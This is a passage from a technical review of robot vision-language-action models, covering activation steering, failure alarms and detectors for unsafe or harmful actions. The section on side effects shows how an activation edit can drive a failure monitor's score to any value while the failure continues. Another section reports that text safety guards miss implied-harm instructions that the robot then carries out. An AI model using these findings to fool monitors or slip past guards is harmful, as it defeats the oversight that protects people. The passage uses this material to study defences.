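The researchers had a vision-language model describe the moments when such features rose, then tested whether the descriptions could identify new clips in which the same feature was active. The average AUROC over 12 combinations of feature and task was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions. Quality varied a lot, and one description scored 0.42, worse than guessing. The description for feature 1578 scored 0.89, but shuffled descriptions reached 0.85 on the same clips, so it added very little.

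A feature like 480 could still help the robot choose a response. If the feature stays high for several seconds, the robot can open its gripper, back away and approach the pot again. A general failure score would not show whether the arm is stuck or heading for the wrong object. Nobody has yet tested whether robots recover more often when they use such features to choose a response.

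## Changing a robot's behaviour by editing its activations

When an alarm goes off, a robot can stop or try again. A program can also change the policy's activations, so that the network plans different movements from the same camera images and instruction. Researchers call this *steering*. It doesn't change the trained weights, and an operator can turn it on or off between calls to the network. Steering requires choosing a direction in activation space, how far to push the activations in that direction, at which layer, and when, and then checking what else has changed.

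### Choosing a direction by its words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found directions without collecting any new robot data. Each layer of a language model contains a *feed-forward* block, whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) · w_i.

The vectors w_i are fixed after training, and the input x determines only their weights f_i(x). Each w_i has the same number of entries as an activation, so the researchers could pass it through the network's final step, which gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. For one vector in π0-FAST, this step gave relatively high probabilities to "slow", "slowest" and "calm", so they treated that vector as a direction for slowness.

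VLA models output only movements, so robot training might have erased such meanings. To check, Häon and colleagues inspected ten random vectors from each layer of π0 and of the vision-language model it was built on. Recognisable patterns were about equally common in both.

To steer the robot, the researchers choose a group of vectors associated with similar words and replace their weights with a constant, whatever the camera shows. If a "slow" vector normally has a weight of 0.3 and the constant is 10, the block adds 9.7 extra copies of that vector to its output.

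They tested this with OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, using groups of 10 or 20 vectors and constants from 2 to 20. The robot's hand moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, and up to 148.5% further in some settings. These figures compare two steered robots, so they don't measure how far either one departed from normal behaviour. The paper doesn't report how often the robot completed its task in these tests.

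The physical tests used a UR5 arm controlled by π0-FAST. The researchers trained the policy on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, carried at three heights, and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. Setting six vectors from the "low" group to 10 produced the lowest paths, and doing the same with the "slow" group produced the slowest movements. Both had more effect than adding words to the instruction. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference. Six random vectors also made little difference, so the effects of "low" and "slow" didn't come merely from disturbing the activations.

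The demonstrations already included low and slow movements, so steering may only have selected behaviour the policy had learned. In the speed test, the researchers computed the steered movements at each step but had the robot carry out the unsteered ones, so the test can't show whether a slowed robot would still have put the seal on the plate. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

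### Making the smallest edit that reaches a target

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, learn the direction from recordings instead of words. They train a linear probe, which they call an *observer*, to read a quantity such as upward movement from the activation x:

reading = w · x + b.

If the reading is already inside the target range, they change nothing. If it is outside, they add

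u = (target − reading) · w / ‖w‖²,

where the target is the nearest end of the range.

Suppose the weights are (3, 4), b is 0 and the activation is (1, 0). The reading is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. To reach 8, the reading has to rise by 5. Since ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, the edit adds 5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.6, 0.8) to the activation. The new activation is (1.6, 0.8), which gives a reading of 4.8 + 3.2 = 8.

This edit has a length of 1. Changing only the first coordinate would take an edit of length 1.67, and changing only the second would take one of length 1.25. A smaller edit should disturb less of the other information in the activation. But the formula uses plain distance rather than the Mahalanobis distance, so even the smallest edit can push an activation outside its normal range.

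In a real policy, the observer's input is the average over all tokens. The program adds the same u to every token, which is the smallest set of changes that moves the average by u.

The formula guarantees the observer's new reading but not the robot's new movement. *ObserverBench* (2026) points out that an observer can correctly measure the distance to a target and still give an unhelpful direction in which to push the activations. For example, Ahmed and colleagues found movement features in π0.5 that had the reverse effect when clamped. To find the cause of a bad result, *ObserverBench* recommends changing the reading while keeping the direction fixed, then changing the direction while keeping the reading fixed.

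Buurmeijer and colleagues tested their edits on π0.5. For each method, they ran 100 simulated rollouts of the wine-bottle task and 50 physical rollouts of each of the other tasks. The table shows how often the robot did what they wanted.

| Preferred behaviour | No steering | Changed instruction | Häon's vectors | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
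| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

In the physical tests, the robot picked up an object successfully with every method, but the researchers didn't test whether it could finish the blender and oven tasks. Fifty correct choices in a row also don't rule out occasional errors, because a robot that picked the fork 6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never picking it in 50 rollouts. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee safety.

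The observers were trained on the 50 unsteered rollouts of the same task, in which the robot had already shown both behaviours. The results therefore show that steering can make an existing behaviour more common, but not that the same direction works in another kitchen or can produce a behaviour the robot never shows without steering.

Editing activations is unnecessary for some goals. In simulation, π0.5 had to lift objects by at most 10 cm, or by at least 20 cm. With the smallest edit, the policy met these limits far more often than it did unsteered, and task success stayed high. Directly limiting the commanded movement also worked well, although the 20 cm limit needed a safety margin. Sampling up to 100 action chunks and picking one that met the limit worked less than 10% of the time and made each call 583% slower, whereas the edit made each call about 1% slower. The case for editing activations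 is stronger for grasps and object choices, which are hard to express as a limit on movement.

### Adjusting the push as the robot moves

A vector added to the activations at a fixed strength doesn't adjust to what the arm is doing. In an example from *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to put a mug in a microwave, but steering the arm strongly upward lifts the mug so high that it hits the top of the microwave. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues therefore use vectors like Häon's but change their strength at every step.

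Their simpler method is a *PID controller*, a standard tool for keeping machines at a set temperature or speed. If e_t is the target height minus the current height, the push is

α_t = K_P · e_t + K_I · (e_0 + … + e_t) + K_D · (e_t − e_{t−1}).

The proportional part is large when the arm is far from the target. The integral part grows if the arm stays too low for long. The derivative part reduces the push when the arm approaches quickly, so that the arm doesn't overshoot. The researchers set the three constants to 4, 0.5 and 1. With an invented target of 0.30 metres, the push would change as follows.

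| Height | Error | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.450 |
| 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.090 | −0.02 | 0.390 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.115 | −0.03 | 0.285 |

The other method uses a small network trained by *reinforcement learning*, meaning it tries different pushes and learns from a reward. The reward combines the current height or speed with a bonus for completing the task. At each step the network receives the activity of ten chosen neurons (each controls the weight of one vector), the change since the last step, the previous pushes and the share of time used. It sets a separate push for each neuron. The researchers train one network per task and start it from the PID controller's pushes. Without that starting point, the success rate fell from 75% to 65%.

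Both methods were tested on OpenVLA in four LIBERO suites. The goal was to make the hand move higher in one test and faster in the other. The results are averages over the four suites.

| Steering | Success, height test | Mean height | Success, speed test | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 79.2 cm | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | 79.1 cm | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 79.0 cm | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
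| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 75.6 cm | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 79.1 cm | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 78.7 cm | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

The learned controller had the highest success rates but hardly changed the height or the speed, so the LIBERO results don't support the claim that it steers the arm while preserving success. The choice of neurons may partly explain the weak steering, because the researchers chose the ten neurons by searching for "up", "down" and four other directions, and the PID controller gives all ten the same push. The gain in success may come from the learned controller's training, which rewarded it for completing the same task.

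Babu and colleagues argue that mean height is misleading because the hand has to come down to grasp things. They prefer to add up the height above a threshold over the whole attempt, but this total can also grow because an attempt takes longer. On X-VLA, a fixed push of 20 raised the total from 162 to 627, while the mean height fell and success dropped from 59% to 25%. In the OpenVLA tests, the total averaged 96.1 with the learned controller and 96.2 without steering.

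Results were better in SimplerEnv, where the learned controller raised the mean speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed push of 20 reached 25.2 cm/s but succeeded in only 14.9% of attempts.

Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence for feedback in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*. They steer *world action models*, which predict future images as well as movements, so the results may not carry over to VLA models. They steer along the difference between activations from normal inputs and from disturbed ones, such as images from a turned camera. At each layer, the controller weighs the activation's squared distance from a target against the squared size of the change, so it makes only a small change when the activation is already close to the target.

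When the camera was turned, feedback raised the success rate of the model Cosmos-Policy from 46.0% to 59.3%, while a fixed push raised it to 49.3%. With noisy images, the fixed push raised success from 26.7% to 67.3%, and feedback raised it to 58.7%. On LingBot-VA, the fixed push cut success with noisy images from 59% to 38%, while feedback lowered it only to 56%. Feedback seems most useful as protection against a poor direction or too strong a push.

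### Editing several directions at once

A single direction may not capture the difference between good and bad attempts. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) uses *conceptors*, which are matrices that rescale an activation along many directions at once. A conceptor multiplies the activation along a direction by r/(r + c), where r is the mean square of the recorded activations along that direction and c is a constant. With c = 1, it keeps 80% of the activation where r is 4 and 20% where r is 0.25.

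COAST builds one conceptor from successful attempts and another from failed ones, then combines them to favour directions that are prominent only in successes. Under the standard rules for combining conceptors, if the success conceptor keeps 80% of the activation along a direction, the combined conceptor keeps 67% when the failure conceptor keeps 20%, but only 19% when the failure conceptor also keeps 80%. A mixing weight determines how much of the rescaled activation replaces the original.

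In every comparison that included both baselines, this method beat random directions and the simpler method of adding the difference between the average successful and average failed activations. But each result is the best of several settings, with 15 rollouts per setting. If a robot succeeded half the time whatever the setting, the best of ten settings would still appear to succeed about 70% of the time. The baseline results were selected the same way, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gains.

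In a version of COAST that uses only successful attempts, the gentlest steering setting was chosen most often. Stronger or more finely timed steering helped on the two tasks where the unsteered robot had room to improve.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that groups three directions into each feature, so that one feature can represent both how strongly something is present and where it lies within a range. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each feature only one direction, so it may need several features to describe a gripper's position.

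In the main steering test, the robot was told to put one object in a basket, and an edit at that object's token was meant to redirect it to another object. With three-dimensional features, the robot went for the other object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 93.3% of them. With ordinary features, the figures were 88.3% and 75.0%. The edits used an average of 2.3 three-dimensional features or 2.5 ordinary ones, but each three-dimensional feature contains three numbers, so the three-dimensional edits weren't smaller.

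The test shows precise control, though a user could get the same result by naming the other object. Editing is more useful when the desired change is hard to describe or when the policy doesn't follow the instruction, as often happened when π0.5 was told how to grasp the mug.

### Choosing the layer

Häon and colleagues compared vectors from the first half of OpenVLA's layers with vectors from the second half. An "up" group of vectors from the early layers moved the hand by an average of 0.007 on the simulator's scale, compared with 0.086 for a group from the late layers and 0.098 for a group from all layers. In π0 and π0-FAST, by contrast, Buurmeijer and colleagues found that a push of fixed size tended to have less effect in later layers.

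Part of the difference may come from how they pushed the activations. Activations get longer in later layers, so a push of length 1 changes an activation of length 10 by 10% but one of length 100 by only 1%. Häon and colleagues didn't use a push of fixed length, and their vectors from late layers may also have matched the word "up" more closely. A fair comparison between layers would scale the push to the typical length of each layer's activations.

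The best layer to edit also depends on what someone wants to change. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes three ways to redirect a robot's reach. An edit to the noun at layer 3 changes which object the robot goes for, an edit to image tokens at layer 7 changes where it perceives the objects, and an edit near the output at layer 23 changes the position it aims for.

The researchers compared each edit with replacing the whole activation at the same place. Editing the three-dimensional features reproduced 84% of the effect of full replacement at the noun, 85% at the image tokens and almost 100% near the output. Ordinary features reproduced 97% at the image tokens. These tests covered only the first planned chunk, and only the noun edit was also tested over whole attempts. An edit to image tokens would have to follow the object across the picture as the arm moves, while the noun stays the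 same.

Hong and colleagues propose a way to estimate how much steering will help a model before trying it. They reduce the activations from normal and disturbed inputs to three dimensions and measure how well a plane separates them. Models with better separation gained more from steering. Separation was clear in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, but weak in LingBot-VA, which gained little. The check takes much less work than testing every layer on a robot, but the evidence comes from only three models.

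### Steering always, on a schedule or after an alarm

Constant steering can rescue attempts that would have failed, but it can also ruin some that would have succeeded. Suppose a robot fails half the time, and steering would rescue 30% of the failures but ruin 20% of the successes. Steering every attempt then raises the success rate by 15 − 10 = 5 percentage points. If an alarm catches 70% of failures in time and goes off in 10% of successes, steering only after the alarm raises the success rate by 10.5 − 1 = 9.5 points.

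The alarm matters more on a reliable robot. If only 10% of attempts fail, constant steering lowers the success rate by 15 points, while steering only after the alarm raises it by 0.3 points. These figures are invented, and their underlying assumption that late steering works as well as early steering may be too optimistic.

Steering on a fixed schedule is simpler than waiting for an alarm to trigger it. Hong and colleagues steer most strongly at the start of an attempt and then gradually reduce the steering. This suits a problem that is present from the first image, such as a turned camera, but it wouldn't help when a cup slips halfway through.

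Tan, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *RL²-VLA*, tested steering after an alarm. They train a small extra policy by reinforcement learning on existing demonstrations. It reads activations from the VLA model's action expert and proposes its own direction at each round of flow matching. SAFE's LSTM reads the action expert too, and its alarm has a conformal threshold that changes over time. When the score is above the threshold, the program blends the two proposals:

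v = w · v_VLA + (1 − w) · v_RL.

The weight w varies around 0.5 from sample to sample, which makes the action chunks more diverse. When the score is below the threshold, the program uses only the VLA model's proposals. In both cases, a separate network called a *verifier* picks the most promising chunk.

The table shows success rates in simulation. Every column uses the verifier and several rewordings of the instruction, so the columns differ only in when the extra policy contributes. The unsteered π0 rates come from subtracting the reported gains.

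| Test | Never | Always | Verifier as trigger | SAFE alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, difficult instructions | 50.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 60.3% |
| π0, unfamiliar scenes | 45.3% | 46.5% | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| π0.5, difficult instructions | 31.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% | 42.7% |

Using the alarm raised success by 2.5, 7.3 and 8.9 points over constant steering. A physical test of putting a roll of tape in a toolbox suggests why. Constant steering disturbed the robot's approach to the tape, which the VLA model could already manage. With the alarm, the VLA model approached and grasped the tape on its own, and steering then made the robot lift it high enough to clear the side of the box.

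This is good evidence that timing the intervention can help, but the gains may be smaller elsewhere. Tan and colleagues recorded 300 rollouts of each task for the detector, and such detectors usually do worse on tasks they haven't seen. The team also tried three false-alarm limits and kept the one that worked best. They didn't test a trigger that turns steering on at random equally often, so some of the gain could come from steering less often rather than from steering at the right moments.

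They also compared planned movements with demonstrations in 1,024 situations where π0 did badly and 1,024 where it did well. Blending reduced the error in the bad situations and increased it in the good ones. This is partly a result of how the situations were chosen, because almost any other policy will look better than π0 where π0 is at its worst and worse where π0 is at its best. The success rates are therefore stronger evidence for the alarm than this comparison is.

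Tan and colleagues' method reads hidden activations but changes the movement that the action expert is generating, not the activations themselves. None of the activation-editing experiments above uses a calibrated failure alarm to trigger the edits, so they don't show that alarm-triggered editing raises task success. The closest available result is the 8.9 points, which come from a different kind of intervention.

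### Responses that leave the activations alone

The demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues also use an alarm, but they move the robot instead of editing its network. When VLA-TuG's score crosses the threshold, the program pauses the policy and chooses a correction based on the predicted type of failure. For a missed grasp, it moves the gripper sideways relative to its recent motion. For a wrong target or a bad placement, it moves the gripper a short distance towards the destination. The policy then resumes from the new position.

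In one demonstration, the instruction is to put a mug on top of a shelf. Without help, the robot puts the mug on the table. After the alarm and a small displacement of the robot, it succeeds. The displacement changes the camera images and joint angles, so the policy computes new activations, but nobody edits the activations directly.

Podolinsky and colleagues present these as demonstrations and didn't measure how often they work. A proper test would also apply the same displacements at random moments, since a small nudge might free a stuck robot even without a prediction. The rule for wrong targets also requires the destination's location, which is easier to get in a simulator than in an unfamiliar kitchen. On new tasks, VLA-TuG often predicts the wrong kind of failure, so the program would often choose the wrong displacement.

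*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a small recovery program takes control when a failure is predicted and the VLA model stays unchanged. Such programs can work with policies that plan movements in very different ways, whereas an activation edit has to be designed for one particular network.

Researchers can also use a feature to change the training data. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* identifies a feature in π0.5 that becomes active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers used it to find recovery scenes in the training data and removed 1.38% of the training signal. To imitate a failure, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp. The retrained robot took an average of 12.9 seconds to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for the original, but still completed all 20 ordinary trials.

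The researchers made recovery worse on purpose to show that they had found the right data. They didn't test whether strengthening the feature after an alarm would make a robot recover sooner.

### Checking for side effects

The most basic check is the success rate on the original task, which Häon and colleagues' simulated tests did not include. When Babu and colleagues used the same kind of steering at a strength of 20, OpenVLA almost never completed a task in the speed test. A robot can also complete a task but cause damage, such as by scraping the microwave door before putting the mug inside, so a test should also record collisions, dropped objects and grip force.

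Experiments should compare steering with a random change to the activations of the same size, to test whether the direction matters. They should also compare it with changing the instruction or limiting the commanded movement, to test whether editing activations is worth the extra effort. The tests should include attempts that need no correction, because false alarms will trigger steering in those attempts too.

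Steering can also make a failure monitor's scores unreliable. If a team used a failure probe as the observer, the smallest edit could lower the probe's score to any chosen value even if the gripper still closed beside the cup. An edit can also accidentally lower the score without preventing the failure when the monitor reads a later layer. The team therefore has to judge recovery by what happens to the cup. It also has to recheck the alarm threshold, because successful steered attempts may produce different scores from successful unsteered ones.

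## Detecting unsafe actions and value violations

Failure detectors learn from labels that record only whether the robot completed its task. If a robot is told to throw away someone's heart medication and does so, the rollout is labeled a success, and a detector trained on it learns to give it a low failure score. If the training data contain no harmful requests, the rollout's activations will probably still resemble those of other smooth attempts, so the score will still be low.

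This is an inference from the labels. The detector experiments above can't confirm it because they scored rollouts by task completion. An unfamiliarity score might rise for some harmful requests because they are unusual, but it would rise just as much for unusual requests that are harmless.

### Danger in successful attempts

The argument is weaker for physical danger, because a failing robot is also more likely to hit or drop something. *SafeManip* (2026) reports that failed attempts broke safety rules about 1.7 to 7 times as often per safety-relevant event as successful ones. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) also found far more violations in failed attempts. A failure detector should therefore catch some unsafe actions.

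A detector that predicts only task failure would still miss many safety violations, because they also occur in successful rollouts. In *SafeStage* (2026), which tested π0.5, GR00T and other policies, 71% of successful rollouts violated a safety requirement, and these unsafe successes made up 24% of all rollouts. The share of rollouts with violations depends heavily on the tasks. In LIBERO, *SafeManip* found violations in only 3–27% of rollouts, counting successes and failures together.

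The overlap between failure and danger can make a failure detector look better at detecting danger than it is. Here are 100 invented rollouts.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 60 | 10 |
| Failed | 15 | 15 |

In a set of 100 rollouts, of which 30 fail and 25 are unsafe, a perfect failure detector raises an alarm in all 30 failures. These include 15 of the 25 unsafe rollouts and 15 of the 75 safe ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.70 for detecting danger. But the detector misses all 10 unsafe successes, so its AUROC for danger among the 70 successful rollouts is 0.5, no better than chance. To find out whether a detector responds to danger, a team has to test it separately on successful rollouts.

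### Predicting collisions

A more direct approach is to predict collisions themselves. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested this on simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. Scores computed from the agents' outputs predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.301 to 0.673. An AUROC of 0.301 is still informative, because reversing the scores would raise it to 0.699. But higher scores were associated with more collisions for some agents and fewer for others, so each agent would need its own calibration.

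Two signals from outside the policy did better. The distance to nearby surfaces, measured by a depth camera, had an AUROC of 0.759 to 0.832. The agent's recent movements had an AUROC of 0.862 to 0.981, mostly because an agent that has just walked into a wall will hit it again if it keeps walking. But movement history can't be used to predict the first contact, which is the one that matters for an arm next to a pan of hot oil. The study used outputs rather than activations, and its agents walked rather than grasped objects, so a probe on a VLA model might do better.

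Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, use a VLA model's attention heads to help avoid collisions. An *attention head* is a part of a layer that computes how much each token draws on the others. They found that a few heads reliably show where the policy's target object is in the image. Their program reads the target from these heads at every step and treats everything else in the scene as an obstacle.

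A *control barrier function* then keeps the arm away from the obstacles. A simple version limits the arm's approach speed in proportion to its distance from an obstacle. At 2 cm/s per centimetre, an arm 10 cm from a pan may approach at up to 20 cm/s, and an arm 1 cm away at up to 2 cm/s. The method needs no training. Earlier filters couldn't follow moving objects because they found obstacles with a separate vision-language model, which was too slow to run repeatedly during an attempt.

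This system takes the target from the policy's internals and uses geometry for everything else. That makes sense given the navigation results, in which geometry predicted first contacts better. But the filter treats the target as safe to touch. If the robot is about to hand a knife to a small child, the filter will steer the arm around the cups and let it pick up the knife.

### The same movement in a harmful setting

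A robot uses much the same movement to hand over a knife as it does to hand over a toy. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao et al., 2026) uses this similarity to pair each harmless task with a hazardous one that has the same layout and requires the same skill. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in one task and on a hotplate in the other. If a policy completes the harmless task but not the hazardous one, lack of skill is a less likely explanation.

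Chen and colleagues trained four policies only on harmless demonstrations. As the policies got better at the harmless tasks, they also got better at the hazardous ones. In simulation, π0 completed 36% of the harmless attempts and 33% of the hazardous ones. The researchers then ran 100 trials of each instruction on a physical Franka arm, using a soft mannequin for the child and harmless stand-ins for the other hazards. They also trained a second version of π0 on extra demonstrations in which the arm, given a hazardous instruction, approaches and then withdraws. The table shows how often each version completed the task.

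| Task | Ordinary training, harmless | Ordinary training, hazardous | With refusals, harmless | With refusals, hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

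Refusal training worked very well here. In simulation, most of the remaining hazardous attempts were in pairs whose instructions and scenes were nearly alike, which suggests the policy had partly learned to recognise particular words and objects.

A robot may fail to complete a hazardous task only because it dropped the object, so failure doesn't show that its policy is safe. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each attempt reached a point where the harm was about to happen, which they call *commit*. On the outlet task, the policy NORA completed slightly fewer hazardous attempts than another policy, VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%), but reached commit in far more (62% against 46%).

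In simulation, π0 committed to 61% of the hazardous attempts and completed 33%. Among the attempts it committed to, a perfect failure detector would raise an alarm only for those the robot failed to complete, which were 28% of all hazardous attempts and a little under half of those that reached commit. As the robot becomes more skilful, the detector would catch fewer of its harmful acts. After refusal training, a failure detector might well raise an alarm when the robot correctly withdraws, because the robot hasn't completed its instruction.

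*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) found that policies without such training rarely refuse dangerous tasks. It tested thirteen policies on starting images and instructions involving dangers such as fire, electricity and injury to a hand. A VLA model can't refuse in words, so the paper counted planned movement close to zero as a refusal.

Chen and colleagues also tested an external judge, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B. It received the instruction and the camera image at the start and about every 20 steps, and the program held the arm still if the model judged the task unsafe. The model recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test, 93% of the dangers to people, and about three-quarters of the food and chemical hazards. It missed every hazard to property, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. It also stopped 33% of the harmless tasks in the fire category and 22% in the dangers-to-people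 category.

The researchers take the judge's results as a sign that vision-language models contain some knowledge about safety and that robot training may suppress this knowledge or leave it unused. But the judge is a different and much larger model than π0's backbone, so its answers don't show what the backbone contained before robot training. Testing that requires probing the same family of models before and after robot training.

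### What robot training does to information about harm

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) took five kitchen tasks from the LIBERO-Goal suite, such as turning on the stove or putting cream cheese in a bowl, and added a reason to each instruction. The task and scene stayed the same, so only the stated reason could make a request harmful.

A language model wrote 15 harmful reasons for each task. Each reason had three versions, which implied the harm, stated it as a fact, or announced it as the speaker's aim, and each also had a harmless control of similar length. Two language models then checked the output and accepted 51 of the 75 reasons. For the robot tests, Karne and Balaji randomly chose seven reasons per task and ran every version and control from five starting layouts, for a total of 700 runs with π0.5.

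The table paraphrases one of the stove examples. The percentages cover all five tasks.

| Version | Why the stove should be on | π0.5 completed the task | People saw harmful intent | Text guards flagged it | π0.5 probe flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Someone is about to cook | 97.1% | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Implied | The cat sits there and should learn not to | 95.4% | 82% | 0–6% | 12% |
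| Stated | The cat sits there and will be burned | 96.6% | 96% | 0–33% | 16% |
| Announced | The speaker wants to burn the cat | 95.4% | 100% | 92–98% | 16% |

π0.5 completed the task about equally often whatever the reason. OpenVLA-OFT, the OpenVLA variant with continuous movements, completed none of its 560 runs with an added reason, but this wasn't caution. It failed with the harmless reasons too, although it completed 19 of 20 runs with the plain instruction and coped with 20 filler words. A test that counted only completed harmful tasks would rate it perfectly safe.

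The text guards are language models that classify chat messages as harmful or harmless. They caught nearly all the announced harm but very little of the implied harm. Karne and Balaji then reset the guards' thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions. At false-alarm rates of about 1–3%, the guard missed the instruction and π0.5 carried it out in 50–90% of the implied-harm runs. For most guards, reducing this share to below 50% required flagging about 10% of the harmless instructions.

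Karne and Balaji averaged the activations over the instruction's tokens and trained a logistic regression probe to separate announced harm from the harmless controls, holding out one task at a time for testing. They tested two families of models, each with a language model, a vision-language model built on it, and a VLA model built on that. In the models without robot training, the probes separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. The table shows how much the AUROC fell from the vision-language model to the VLA model.

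| Harm | PaliGemma to π0.5 | Prismatic to OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Implied | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Stated | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Announced | 0.03 | 0.14 |

All six drops are statistically significant. The VLA probes still rank instructions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83 for π0.5 and 0.80 for OpenVLA-OFT when the harm is stated as a fact. But when used as an alarm, the π0.5 probe flagged only 12–16% of the harmful instructions. This is partly because each threshold was based on only 40 to 47 harmless instructions, so a single high-scoring one could push the threshold above the scores of most harmful instructions. Karne and Balaji call the flag rates indicative only.

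The near-perfect scores before robot training may also be less meaningful than they seem. A *bag-of-words* classifier, which uses only which words occur, not their order, scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the same instructions. The harmful versions evidently used different vocabulary from the harmless ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting those words. As an alarm, this classifier flagged 57% of the implied harm, far more than the π0.5 probe.

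Karne and Balaji point out that vocabulary can't explain the drop, because every model read the same text. But the later layers of π0.5 may have lost information about harm, or they may only have lost some information about the exact words. They excluded the first quarter of the layers in every model because a probe there mostly detects words. When the search for the best layer included the earliest layers, it usually chose one of them, and the AUROC was 0.96 to 1.00 for both VLA models.

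A lower AUROC also doesn't prove that the information is gone. Later layers might encode it in a form that a linear probe can't decode, or it might be in layers outside the search. Both VLA models had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, where each task has a single fixed instruction, so their training put little pressure on them to keep information beyond what identifies the task. A general version of π0.5, trained on more varied instructions, might retain more.

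### Suppressing hazardous concepts

*SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with OpenVLA and π0.5. It builds a dictionary of directions in activation space, each linked to a concept such as "knife", "gasoline" or "bowl", and weakens those linked to hazardous concepts while the robot works.

To find a direction for each concept, the researchers first use a vision-language model to list the objects in a set of training scenes. A language model then writes roughly 40 instructions that mention each object and rates how dangerous the object is, from 0 to 1. The researchers run every instruction through the VLA model with an image and save the last layer's activation. For each concept, they apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the saved activations and use the first component as the concept's direction.

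The PCA step can give different directions depending on whether it subtracts the average activation first. Suppose three instructions about gasoline produce the activations (5, −2), (5, 0) and (5, 2). They share the 5, so the first coordinate is the better candidate for "gasoline". Standard PCA subtracts the average and finds the direction of greatest variation, which here is the second coordinate, where the instructions differ. Without the subtraction, PCA finds the first coordinate. The formula in Wen and colleagues' analysis doesn't subtract the average, so it would find the shared part. But instructions about gasoline also share features with every other instruction, so the direction could partly reflect those features rather than gasoline.

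The directions seem to correspond to their concepts. For each of seven directions, the researchers looked at the ten new examples with the strongest response. On average, 88% of these examples matched the concept, compared with 26% for random directions.

While the robot works, the program expresses the activation h as a combination of the dictionary's directions. With the directions as the columns of D, it chooses the strengths z that minimise

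‖h − Dz‖² + α Σ_i |z_i| + β Σ_i z_i².

The second term keeps most strengths at zero, and the third makes the result more stable when directions overlap. The danger score is

s = Σ_i w_i |z_i|,

where w_i is the danger rating of concept i. If the score exceeds 0.85, the program takes the eight hazardous concepts that contribute most and reduces their strengths by 60%. It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

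For example, suppose "gasoline" has a rating of 0.9 and a strength of 0.8, and "stove" has a rating of 0.5 and a strength of −0.6. They contribute 0.72 and 0.30, so the score is 1.02 and the program intervenes, changing the strengths to 0.32 and −0.24. The score ignores the sign of each strength because the sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary.

Wen and colleagues tested this on LIBERO tasks after changing the instructions to name a hazard, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove. For comparison, they put a written safety warning before the instruction.

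| Policy | Defence | Harmful tasks completed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 84.7% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA | Written warning | 41.2% | 67.4% |
| OpenVLA | Concept dictionary | 7.8% | 75.8% |
| π0.5 | None | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| π0.5 | Written warning | 44.5% | 69.2% |
| π0.5 | Concept dictionary | 9.1% | 76.9% |

The dictionary stopped most of the harmful tasks and lowered success on the ordinary ones by about 3 percentage points. In another test, weakening only one concept, such as "knife" or "gasoline", reduced harmful behaviour on related tasks by 57 points on average, and reduced success on similar harmless tasks by 1.4 points.

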